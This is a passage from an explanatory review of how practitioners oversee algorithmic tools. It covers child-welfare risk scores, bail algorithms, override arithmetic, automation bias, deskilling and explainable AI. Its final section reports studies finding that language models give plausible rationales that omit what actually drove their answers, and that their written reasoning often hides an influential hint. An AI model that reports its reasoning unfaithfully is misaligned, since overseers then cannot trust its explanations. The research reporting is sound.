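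The outcome the tool predicts may also leave out what the practitioner has to decide. Screeners mostly have to decide whether a child is in immediate danger. A supervisor said that teenagers reported only for missing school could get high scores because of their families' history with public services, though truancy did not put a 15-year-old at high risk. One screener pointed out that the agency's involvement makes removal more likely, because "we're the only ones that can remove the children".

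A score of 20 for a child in custody may be an accurate prediction. A screener who departs from it is considering something the tool does not predict, so her decision could be right even if the prediction comes true. By contrast, a screener who notices that the report names the wrong father has found an error in the score. Evaluators can check for such errors fairly easily, but it is much harder for them to judge whether a screener was right to consider something else.

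### Scores that a technical fault made wrong

For more than a year after the tool's launch, some of the scores it displayed were wrong, though most of the errors were small. Database queries returned zeros for some items, which could leave part of a family's history out of the calculation. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault as an accidental experiment, since giving screeners false scores on purpose would have been unethical. For 11,802 reports between August 2016 and December 2017, they compared the displayed score with the one the tool should have shown and looked at what the staff did.

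The staff clearly took the tool into account. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but which kinds of reports they screened in changed. Of the reports that should have had the mandatory label, they screened in 71%, up from 58%.

Screeners also noticed when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, against about 30% of the others. The caseworkers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the under-scored reports and only 15% of the others, which suggests that the screeners had spotted real needs. Screeners were also as likely to screen in a report that should have had the mandatory label as one that had it, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

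The staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all reports with the mandatory label for investigation, and 57% of those labeled by mistake. The lower rate suggests they noticed some of the errors, and some of the mislabeled families they screened in would have been investigated anyway. Below the highest scores, overestimates had little effect on the staff's decisions.

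The screeners could do this because they still had access to the county's records, which contained the correct history that the tool had misread. The study is therefore good evidence that people can catch a tool's errors about facts they can look up. It is weaker evidence about facts that no record contains, such as a relative's visit. The benchmark was also the tool's corrected score, which can still be wrong about a child.

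De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these screeners had learned to make decisions without a score, and they ask whether people hired later would do as well. By 2021, four of the nine screeners interviewed had never done the job without the tool.

### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions that staff with access to the tool made between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy in which the tool decided alone. The policy would have screened in every report that scored 15 or more and no others. Under it, 71% of Black children and 51% of white children would have been screened in, a gap of 20 percentage points. The staff screened in 61.8% of Black children and 52.8% of white children, a gap of 9 points.

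In April 2022, shortly before the researchers presented the paper, the county told them that it used different data and exclusions for its own analyses, and it sent them a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in an *Extended Analysis*, ran everything again. The main finding held, with a gap of 17.9 points for the imagined policy and 7.1 for the staff. However, the comparison of accuracy reversed:

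| | Original analysis | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Black–white gap, tool alone | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Black–white gap, staff with the tool | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Accurate decisions, tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accurate decisions, staff with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

Stapleton and colleagues no longer believe that these data show whether the tool or the staff were more accurate. The measure of accuracy was also rough. It counted a decision to screen in as accurate if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, but an investigation can change the chance of both.

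The corrected figures also show that the racial gap changed little after the tool arrived. Staff had previously screened in 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children, a gap of 7.8 points, compared with 7.1 points afterwards. So the staff avoided a wider gap that full automation might have produced, but the county never automated the decision.

The mandatory label covered only 26% of children, but it went to 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a wider gap than the staff's. Screening in more children (58% on the corrected data) therefore does not seem to be the only reason the imagined policy looks worse. A more serious limitation is that the researchers used corrected scores for the months of the fault, so some of the apparent disagreements were with scores the screeners never saw. A smaller gap is also not necessarily fairer, because children's needs may differ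 between groups.

The interviews help explain the smaller racial gap. Six screeners and three supervisors said the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services and too low if they had little. Black families in the county have more such contact on average, so discounting it would narrow the gap even if nobody was thinking about race. One supervisor said the smaller gap was "not the intention, just the outcome". Five screeners did consider race, to allow for bias among the people who report families. Staff also discussed uncertain cases with each other across their cubicles, which may have offset some individual biases.

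Other researchers have compared staff who have a score with staff who do not, which is closer to the choice an agency faces. In a study that a journal accepted in May 2026, Katherine Rittenhouse and her colleagues found that the Allegheny tool reduced racial disparities in screening and in removals from home. In Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, the estimated gap in removal rates among screened-in reports falls from 4.3% to 1.2%. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that access to a score reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children. The paper suggests that a low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

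These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. The tool alone would probably have produced a wider gap than the staff did, and the staff may still have done better with the tool than without it. The Allegheny studies do not show that practitioners are fair and algorithms are unfair.

### Learning to read the score

To use contextual knowledge well, a screener needs some idea of what the score already includes. Kawakami and colleagues found that most of the staff knew very little about this, even after years of using the tool. The county had published detailed documentation online but told its own screeners little, because the designers feared they would game the tool.

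The staff worked out for themselves how the tool scored. They bet on what a score would be before running the tool, and they discussed surprising results with one another. They also experimented, for example by running the score with a family member left out of the report, then putting the person back and running it again. This worked because a screener could re-run a score before anyone acted on it. A ward nurse cannot safely experiment this way in a live medical record.

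Much of what they learned was right. They were broadly right that repeated referrals raised the score and that younger children scored higher. They also believed that adding people to a report raised the score, which was true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but listing more children lowered it. Sometimes the experiments gave no answer. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 between runs with no apparent change in the inputs.

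Some mistaken beliefs could lead to worse decisions. One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then added allegations of substance abuse and neglect, reran the tool and saw the score rise. The tool had included broad types of allegation since 2018. Someone who thinks a drug allegation doesn't affect the score may count it twice by also weighing it separately. The secrecy also did not prevent gaming. One worker who believed that allegations mattered said they did not want to "go super crazy" when entering them, in case they raised the score unfairly.

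The interviews also give reason to doubt practitioners' accounts of their own judgment. One screener said the score had never changed her recommendation, but she changed one in front of the researchers, from screening out to screening in, because the score was high. Some staff said they occasionally followed a high score against their own judgment because managers reviewed how often they overrode it. Because the study covered 13 people in one office, it can show how they interpreted the tool but not whether their interpretations led to better decisions.

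### When discretion makes decisions worse

American bail judges may see a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. They have similar discretion to depart from it, but their record is less encouraging. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Alex Albright of judges in Kentucky, where racial gaps grew after risk scores were introduced. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of the study, the resulting decisions were more unequal than both the judges' earlier decisions and the algorithm's recommendations.

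In a 2023 working paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined whether bail judges' overrides of an algorithm were accurate. This is difficult to measure because nobody finds out whether a detained defendant would have broken the conditions of release, so the economists developed statistical methods to account for the missing outcomes. They concluded that most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that many of their overrides were no better than chance. A small minority did better than the algorithm, and their overrides were also fairer.

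The judges who did well appeared more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to very striking events. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang call this evidence only suggestive. It is plausible, though, because a judge who is free to override the algorithm can act on extra information or on an overreaction. She might learn from a lawyer that a defendant has just moved in with a sister who will drive him to court, which the algorithm cannot know. She might also be shaken by a lurid detail in the police report that has little bearing on whether he will turn up.

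The studies don't show that screeners do better than judges, because the two groups faced different tasks. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether screeners noticed a fault in the data, while the bail study tested whether judges could beat a working algorithm at predicting what people would do, which is much harder. Conditions also differ, since an Allegheny decision passes through at least two people.

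Across the studies, contextual knowledge improves on a tool's output when it is relevant to the decision, the tool's inputs do not contain it, and the practitioner weighs it consistently from case to case. Information about the visiting relative is relevant and absent from the inputs. But if a screener asks only some callers who is staying in the home, families will get different treatment depending on whom she asked.

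The parent with the old criminal record is a harder case. The tool may already have the record, and perhaps the clean years too, so setting the offences aside improves the decision only if the tool gives them too much weight for people like this parent. The screener cannot see the weights. She may also be quicker to believe in a new life for some parents than for others, and she would be unlikely to notice this from her own cases. The county could compare how its staff treat old offences across many families, and it could tell them what the score includes. Without that information, a screener has trouble telling whether what she knows is new to the tool. (How often overrides have to be right to be worth making is a separate calculation.)

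### Misjudging what workers do

Screeners could send comments on a score to the people who maintained the tool, but some gave up on commenting. One said the replies mostly explained why the score was right. In *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work*, Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on AI in social work, home health care and school teaching. They see the screeners' experience as part of a wider pattern in work that is done mostly by women and that American society has long undervalued.

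Some argue that the people who commission and build AI tools for frontline jobs tend to overestimate AI and underestimate the workers. Because they misunderstand what the work involves, they leave the workers out of the design, put managers' goals first and test the tool in ways that favour it. The employer then requires staff to use it. When the tool performs poorly, the staff get the blame. Their expertise is then valued even less, which makes the next failure more likely.

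According to the review, the creators of the Allegheny tool sought social workers' views only after developing the model, using narrow surveys that checked whether staff had understood a brief training. An earlier, broader conversation might have revealed that screeners' training and legal duties direct them to immediate risks, which a two-year prediction does not measure.

Home health aides, who help elderly and disabled people with washing, meals and housework, have had even less influence. A 2022 literature survey found only nine studies of technology meant to support them, and in seven the aides were only one of several groups of possible users. Funders have invested far more in care robots. A review of 27 papers found the robots' effectiveness mixed at best, partly because care workers had to operate and maintain them. Teachers often have no say in whether their school adopts an AI tutoring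 system, and developers and school districts may blame its shortcomings on the teachers' incompetence.

Developers also built early decision-support tools for doctors without consulting them, and the doctors ignored the tools. Because doctors were free to do this, developers had a strong reason to find out what they needed. But an aide or a screener who has to use a tool can't show her dissatisfaction by ignoring it, and high usage figures may even make the tool look like a success.

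The review builds its argument from existing cases rather than testing it. It covers occupations its authors had already worked with, and several authors had carried out the Allegheny interviews. Tools for doctors have also failed often, so low status cannot be the whole explanation. But the review's account of what gets lost is convincing. A nurse quoted in it said of home-care aides that "when something changes they notice but are not taken seriously". A tool working from old records will miss a change in a client's condition that nobody has recorded.

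## Can practitioners tell when a tool is wrong?

Screeners in Allegheny County caught many scores that a technical fault had made too low. But a practitioner who questions a tool will sometimes do so when it is right, which can add errors. Suppose a tool answers yes or no in 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. A practitioner reviews every answer and reverses 60 of the 100 errors, but she also reverses 10% of the 900 correct answers, or 90 of them. The 40 errors she missed and the 90 she introduced add up to 130, which is more than the 100 there would have been if she had never intervened. If she had reversed only 5% of the correct answers, she would have introduced 45 errors, for a total of 85.

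### When overrides reduce errors

Let e be the tool's error rate, h the share of its errors that the practitioner catches, and f the share of its correct outputs that she reverses. Her overrides remove errors in h·e of all cases and introduce them in f·(1−e). They help only if h·e is greater than f·(1−e), which means that more than half of her overrides must be right. In the example, 60 of her 150 overrides were right when she reversed 10% of the correct outputs, and 60 of 105 were right when she reversed 5%.

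If the vendor improves the tool until it errs in only 2% of cases, and the practitioner still catches 60% of the errors, she fixes 12 of the 20 errors in 1,000 cases. To leave fewer errors than the tool would make alone, she must reverse fewer than 12 of the 980 correct outputs, or about 1.2%. The table gives this limit for several error rates. Its last column shows how many times more likely she must be to reverse a wrong output than a correct one. This ratio is (1−e)/e, where e is the tool's error rate, and it doesn't depend on the share of errors she catches.

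| Tool's error rate | Limit on correct outputs reversed, if she catches 60% of errors | Required ratio of h to f |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 4 |
| 10% | 6.7% | 9 |
| 5% | 3.2% | 19 |
| 2% | 1.2% | 49 |

Better tools are therefore harder to correct. A practitioner who catches 60% of errors and reverses 5% of correct outputs improves on the results of a tool with a 10% error rate. If she reviews a tool with a 2% error rate in the same way, her review does harm, because it leaves 57 errors in 1,000 cases and the tool alone would have made 20. Her patients are still better off than they were with the less accurate tool.

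The rule works only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and often they are not. At a child-welfare hotline, missing a child in danger may be much worse than making an unnecessary visit. If it is ten times worse, sending a caseworker against the tool's advice is worthwhile as long as more than one such override in 11 is right. About four in five patients whom the Stanford alert flagged did not go on to deteriorate. A nurse who ignored every alert would therefore be right most of the time, but she would also ignore the warnings about the one in five or so who did deteriorate.

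The rule also assumes that the practitioner reverses an output without checking further. A nurse who doubts an alert can often retake the patient's blood pressure, and if her doubt was mistaken, she loses a few minutes but avoids an error. That makes a reviewer with time to check much more useful than one who must accept or reject the output immediately. Finally, the arithmetic covers only yes-or-no decisions, in which rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the correct one.

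### Comparing people and AI with each alone

Few studies report h and f, but many compare people who use an AI system with the system on its own. If the people do worse than the system, they must have lost more than they gained by departing from it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two groups' average scores in standard deviations.

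People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When the people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a set of experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time in each of two tasks. People who had to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. People who classified pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have reversed most of its errors while keeping nearly all its correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion.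 This fits these results, since someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for telling a wrong output from a right one.

Most of those experiments predate the wide use of large language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore had AI agents search for newer experiments on generative AI, select the eligible ones and extract their results. The agents found 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The human researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Medical Economics reported a similar result in medicine in August 2026, citing a review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians working with AI did no better than the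 AI alone.

These averages combine experiments with very different results, and they come mostly from tasks that researchers set up with a known right answer. In many of these tasks, the person sees only the review or picture that the AI sees, so has no contextual knowledge to add.

The child-protection trial *Better Together?* tested a tool in the field with people who had information the tool lacked. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a randomly chosen set of families, they could consult a foster-care risk score similar to Allegheny's. The agency had deliberately limited the score to past records, so that only the team knew about the current allegation. Among the 4,681 children in the trial, those whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Teams with access to the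 score did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores.

The law did not permit a trial of the algorithm alone, so the researchers estimated what would have happened if it had chosen the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, it did no better than the teams that used it. Some children had the maximum score of 20 but the teams decided not to investigate them. These children later suffered much more harm than average if the teams could not see the score, but little more than average if they could. This suggests that teams who saw the score had good reasons for not investigating these children, although the difference between the two groups is only marginally significant. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score prompted workers to talk more about custody and recent changes in the family.

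### Following wrong advice

Experiments on automation bias give professionals advice that the researchers know to be wrong. One of the clearest was a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly:

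| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience clearly helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of those mammograms wrong. The size of the effect in a real clinic is uncertain, because the readers knew they were in a study and no patient depended on their answers. Still, unlike a ward nurse, who cannot inspect the inputs to a risk score, radiologists can look at the image themselves.

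Hospitals might try to solve the problem by training staff to question AI. Qazi and colleagues tested physicians with such training in a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients, using their usual resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians saw unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

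Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the physicians' reasoning. Those given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages cover all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice as large. Performance was worse with flawed recommendations even though physicians did not have to use the advice. About 70% of them consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

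Bad advice still misled physicians in the trial after 20 hours of training. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because it had no group of untrained physicians. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have on their own. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations reduced accuracy below what participants achieved unaided.

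A usable tool would also make errors in far fewer than half the cases, so the physicians probably had more opportunity to become suspicious than they would have in a clinic, where errors would be rare.

Noticing that advice is bad may not be enough to recover from it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians attempted a diagnosis, saw a language model's answer and tried again. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempt was often no better than the first, and sometimes worse. The physicians did tend to rate those answers as neutral or poor, so they seem to have sensed a problem. But few doctors can recall every rare blood disease, and doubting a wrong diagnosis does not bring the right one to mind. (The estimated effect is very imprecise.)

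Records of actual care confirm that clinicians sometimes accept wrong advice. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study of automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases. The clinicians could examine the trace themselves, which is probably why they rejected the other wrong readings.

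The trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors copied a chatbot's conclusions. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes by doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from notes by other doctors, and it did little better than chance. The two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ detectably either. These results are reassuring about wholesale copying in routine care, but the notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot or if it had mostly agreed with them. The comparison also does not show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

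A practitioner is more likely to override a tool correctly if she has some indication of which outputs to doubt. In a follow-up to the Pakistani trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six patients with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations were deliberately flawed. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. The researchers derived these ratings from three other language models. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

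The trial cannot separate the effects of the two pieces of information, but the rating for each case seems more promising. An overall accuracy figure can make a physician more or less suspicious of every answer, which tends to move h and f in the same direction. A rating that turns red mainly on wrong answers can raise h without raising f much. But the rating would fail whenever the other models made the same mistake, and real errors may be more alike across models than the ones the researchers inserted.

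### Rejecting good advice

Under-reliance can also harm patients or clients, but it gets less attention than automation bias, perhaps because it leaves no bad output to point at. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) measured both failures in an experiment with 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help people apply for many benefits, including food assistance under the federal SNAP programme. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP, whose rules are complicated. One group had no help, while the others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance so that between 53% and 100% of them were correct, depending on the caseworker.

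Without chatbot suggestions, the caseworkers got 49% of the questions right. Their accuracy rose to 57% with the least accurate chatbots (53 to 73% correct), 73% with the middle group (80 to 93%) and 76% with the best (96 to 100%). On the questions that unaided caseworkers found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two thirds, so the caseworkers followed bad advice on questions many of them could have answered themselves.

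Caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. With a nearly perfect chatbot, they still got about 24% of the questions wrong, so they must have missed at least a fifth of the questions where the suggestion was right. By the arithmetic above, even someone who catches every error of a 96% accurate chatbot will do worse than the chatbot alone if they reverse more than about 4% of its correct answers. The gap between the chatbot's accuracy and the caseworkers' was widest on hard questions. With suggestions that were always correct, caseworkers got 65% of those questions right, compared with 22% for the group without help. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling-off the "AI underreliance plateau".

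The caseworkers were not necessarily being stubborn, since nobody had told them how accurate the suggestions were and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. They had to weigh an unfamiliar chatbot against their own memory of the rules. More than a third also failed an attention check, although their accuracy did not differ significantly from the others'. At work, caseworkers could check the policy manual, which would help them reject wrong suggestions and accept surprising but correct ones.

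The real chatbot that inspired the experiment answered 85% of the questions correctly. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over the course of a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles. They may have been consulting it only on unusual cases, which would not necessarily be a failure. But the chatbot helped most with the hardest cases, so a caseworker who forgot about it could miss its help when it was most useful.

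Doctors have shown a similar reluctance. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some physicians access to a language model and left others with conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 physicians, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who did not have it. Some of that gap may come from how the physicians phrased their questions, but they evidently gained very little from a model that was better at the task than they were. Medical Economics reports that about three quarters of studies on algorithm aversion have found it, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts.

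Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, studied the earlier choice of whether to consult a tool regularly. They interviewed 16 people in the United States who worked in, or had closely studied, journalism, law, medicine or the public sector. They concluded that the choice depends on people's professional background, their view of the tool, the consequences they might face and the likely effects on others.

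Differences between fields suggest that much of the apparent aversion to AI has practical causes. Journalists, lawyers and public-sector staff used AI to search large collections of documents. Doctors seldom did, though it could have saved them hours of reading patients' histories. They doubted that the tools had been shown to be safe, had established risk scores to use instead, and worried about malpractice. One interviewee said that doctors who are liable for a patient do not want an algorithm's instructions unless someone else takes on that liability. Lawyers likewise remain solely responsible to the client even when a vendor has promised to compensate the firm for a chatbot's errors.

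A doctor in that position may have sensible personal reasons to ignore a tool that would help her patients on average. If she follows it and it is wrong, she may have to explain why she trusted software. If she relies on her own judgment and makes an ordinary mistake, she can give reasons that her colleagues will recognise. Telling her that the tool is accurate will not remove this reason for caution. The incentive reverses where managers count overrides, as some Allegheny staff found.

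Some interviewees also wanted to be able to argue with a tool. A participant from the legal field pointed out that a defence attorney can cross-examine an expert who predicts that a client will reoffend, but cannot cross-examine a risk score. Several interviewees were more positive about chatbots because they could ask them follow-up questions. Being able to do so may encourage people to use a tool without making them better at judging it, since a chatbot's reply to a challenge may be as mistaken as its original answer. The study included only 16 interviews, several with researchers, so it can suggest reasons for avoiding AI but cannot show how common they are.

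### Why experience with a tool teaches so little

For some tasks, practitioners can learn a tool's weaknesses by using it repeatedly. An interviewee told Yu and colleagues that when an AI tool provides a wrong spreadsheet formula, the mistake is obvious because the formula doesn't work. The user discovers the error within seconds, without harm to anyone, and gradually learns which requests are safe.

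Practitioners who make decisions about people seldom find out when a tool was wrong. In the county that *Better Together?* studied, families that the team chose not to investigate usually heard nothing from the agency, and often never learned that somebody had reported them. If a low score had misled the team, the child might end up in hospital months later without anyone telling the social workers who had discussed the case. The teams did not see children's medical histories, and the researchers could detect such harm only because they had linked the agency's files to hospital records from across the state.

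Following the advice can also hide its error. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a caseworker that a pensioner applying for food assistance cannot deduct the cost of travelling to medical appointments from her income. The caseworker passes this on, the pensioner doesn't claim the deduction, and no official has reason to tell her she could have. If the chatbot makes the opposite mistake, the pensioner claims a deduction she is not due and the agency may reject it. So the caseworker would tend to hear about advice that was too generous but not advice that was too strict. Over time, the caseworker could come to trust the chatbot most when it says a client is not entitled to something.

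The same thing happens when a practitioner rejects good advice. A doctor who dismisses a correct suggestion of a rare disease and treats a common one may see the patient improve for a while, or may never see the patient again. Unless someone later makes the right diagnosis and tells her, she will remember the case as one in which she was right to overrule the tool.

Even a practitioner who follows a patient closely may not see an outcome that clearly shows whether the tool was wrong. A specialist planning radiation treatment may have several acceptable plans, which trade off the dose to the tumour against damage to healthy tissue. If the tool proposes a slightly worse plan and the patient does reasonably well, nobody will identify an error.

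Even with prompt and honest feedback, practitioners would learn slowly about a good tool, because its errors are rare. A tool that errs in 2% of cases has about a 36% chance of getting 50 in a row right, and one that errs in 4% has about a 13% chance. A nurse who has seen 50 correct outputs in a row therefore has only weak evidence about which tool she is using, and she may never have seen what its errors look like. Pooling the experience of a whole ward would help, but somebody would have to record the errors and circulate them.

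Tools that write text are also hard to check because a language model's draft can be equally fluent whether or not it is right. A colleague who is unsure will often hesitate or say so, which tells the listener what to check, but a discharge summary that omits an allergy reads as smoothly as one that includes it. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that such confident language increases automation bias, but reports finding no study that had tested this directly. Some errors are still obvious. One of the people Yu and colleagues interviewed had asked a model for vaccine analogies suited to different communities, and it suggested a bulletproof vest for Black Americans. Anyone who read that would see the problem, but only someone who knows what should be in a text would notice an omission.

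*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to automated advice as it becomes harder to verify. Checking takes effort, and practitioners on a busy shift may have no realistic alternative to deferring. But errors in advice that is hard to check are then the least likely to be noticed, so practitioners get less feedback on the outputs they rely on most.

Experience with the task does seem to help. The senior radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had never used the supposed AI product, so they had no advantage in knowing how it behaved. They resisted its wrong suggestions more often than less experienced radiologists did, presumably because they were better at reading mammograms. A hospital that wants its staff to catch errors therefore depends on skills they acquired by doing the work themselves.

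### Loss of skill

Those skills may fade when a tool takes over the work, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed 42 staff at a five-site North American hospital system during the first year of an AI tool for planning radiation treatment. The group included radiation oncologists, medical physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, who work out how to aim the radiation at a tumour. The tool produced a first plan, which the staff could adjust. The researchers interviewed staff and ran workshops throughout the year, and watched people use the tool in 52 sessions.

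The tool was a success by the hospital's usual measures, with planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But within a few months some staff began to say that their judgment was getting worse. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." One dosimetrist used to draft three or four candidate plans by hand and now often stopped at one or two after seeing the tool's. A physicist said that the tool's suggestions had all started to look right to him, even when they were not perfect. When an administrator asked what the problem was if everything looked good, staff could not have answered him from any measurement the hospital was taking.

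By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. The researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without the tool, and they took longer than they used to. This is weak evidence of a decline in skill, because the exercise was informal, the comparison with the past seems to rest on memory, and people used to a fast tool may find the old method tedious. A slower planner may also still recognise a bad plan. The interviews are better evidence that staff checked the tool's plans less thoroughly than they had checked their own.

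There is similar evidence from endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera and sometimes use AI that points out suspicious growths. Both Ehsan and colleagues and Medical Economics cite research in which endoscopists who had worked with such AI became worse at finding growths without it. This matters because the AI may be unavailable or make mistakes, and the same skill helps a doctor notice a growth that the AI has missed.

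Loss of skill lowers h in the override rule, the share of the tool's errors that the practitioner catches. If the tool errs in 2% of cases and h falls from 60% to 30%, she can reverse only about 0.6% of the correct outputs, instead of 1.2%, before her overrides add more errors than they remove. She may respond by overriding less. She would then introduce fewer errors, but she would also catch few of the tool's errors, while the hospital continued to count her as its safeguard.

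The loss of skill may affect new staff differently. In the radiation study, veterans said they ignored the tool in unusual cases, such as a patient with odd anatomy, while less experienced colleagues sometimes trusted it even then. A dosimetrist who has planned by hand for ten years may lose some skill and regain it with practice, but one who starts after the tool arrives may never learn to plan without it. A hospital that looks only for decline would miss this, because it has no earlier performance to compare with the new dosimetrist's work.

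A few of the staff kept in practice in their own ways. One made at least one plan a week without the tool. A physicist ran a weekly bet in which the team predicted the tool's output before running it, and the others bought coffee for whoever came closest. The bet takes little time and makes people form a judgment before they see the output, but it rewards them for anticipating the tool rather than for finding its mistakes. Planning manually each week is better practice for finding mistakes, but it takes up time that the tool was supposed to save. When one physicist argued for setting aside time for manual planning, an administrator suggested that the idea would be hard to sell while the department was working 15% faster.

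## Do explanations of a tool's outputs help practitioners judge them?

Explainable AI, in which a tool shows the reasons for its outputs, has done surprisingly little in experiments to help people catch errors. The approach is appealing because if software showed why it had aimed the radiation as it did, a dosimetrist might notice a bad plan without drawing up her own. Adding explanations also seems to cost almost nothing, while administrators may be reluctant to pay for time to plan by hand.

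### What the software can show

"Explanation" can refer to several displays that have little in common technically. Some report what the model calculated, and others may not.

| What the practitioner sees | How the software produces it | Does it report the model's computation? |
|---|---|---|
| A confidence figure | It displays the probability the model calculated, or measures how far several versions of the model disagree | Yes, though the figure may not match how often the model is right |
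| The factors behind a score | In a regression, it multiplies each measurement by its weight; in a complex model, it estimates how much each input changed the score | Exactly for a regression, approximately for a complex model |
| A highlighted region of an image | It calculates which parts of the image most affect the output | In part, and some methods do so poorly |
| A written rationale | A language model generates it in the same way as any other text | Not reliably |
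| A link to the source record | It attaches a statement to an entry that appears to support it | No, but it gives the practitioner evidence to check |

A list of factors would show a nurse exactly how her patient's Epic deterioration score came to 65, but the weights on those factors could still be wrong for patients like hers.

Highlighted images, which are meant to show the pixels that most affected a model's output, are harder to interpret. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained models with random numbers and found that some highlighting methods still produced much the same picture, so those pictures can't have revealed much about what the models had learned. Even when a highlight correctly marks the patch of lung that affected the output, a doctor has to guess whether the model responded to a shadow, a rib or a tube.

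A language model's rationale may have even less to do with how it reached its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible justifications that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported in 2025 that this text also often left out a hint that had changed the answer.

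### The argument for explanations

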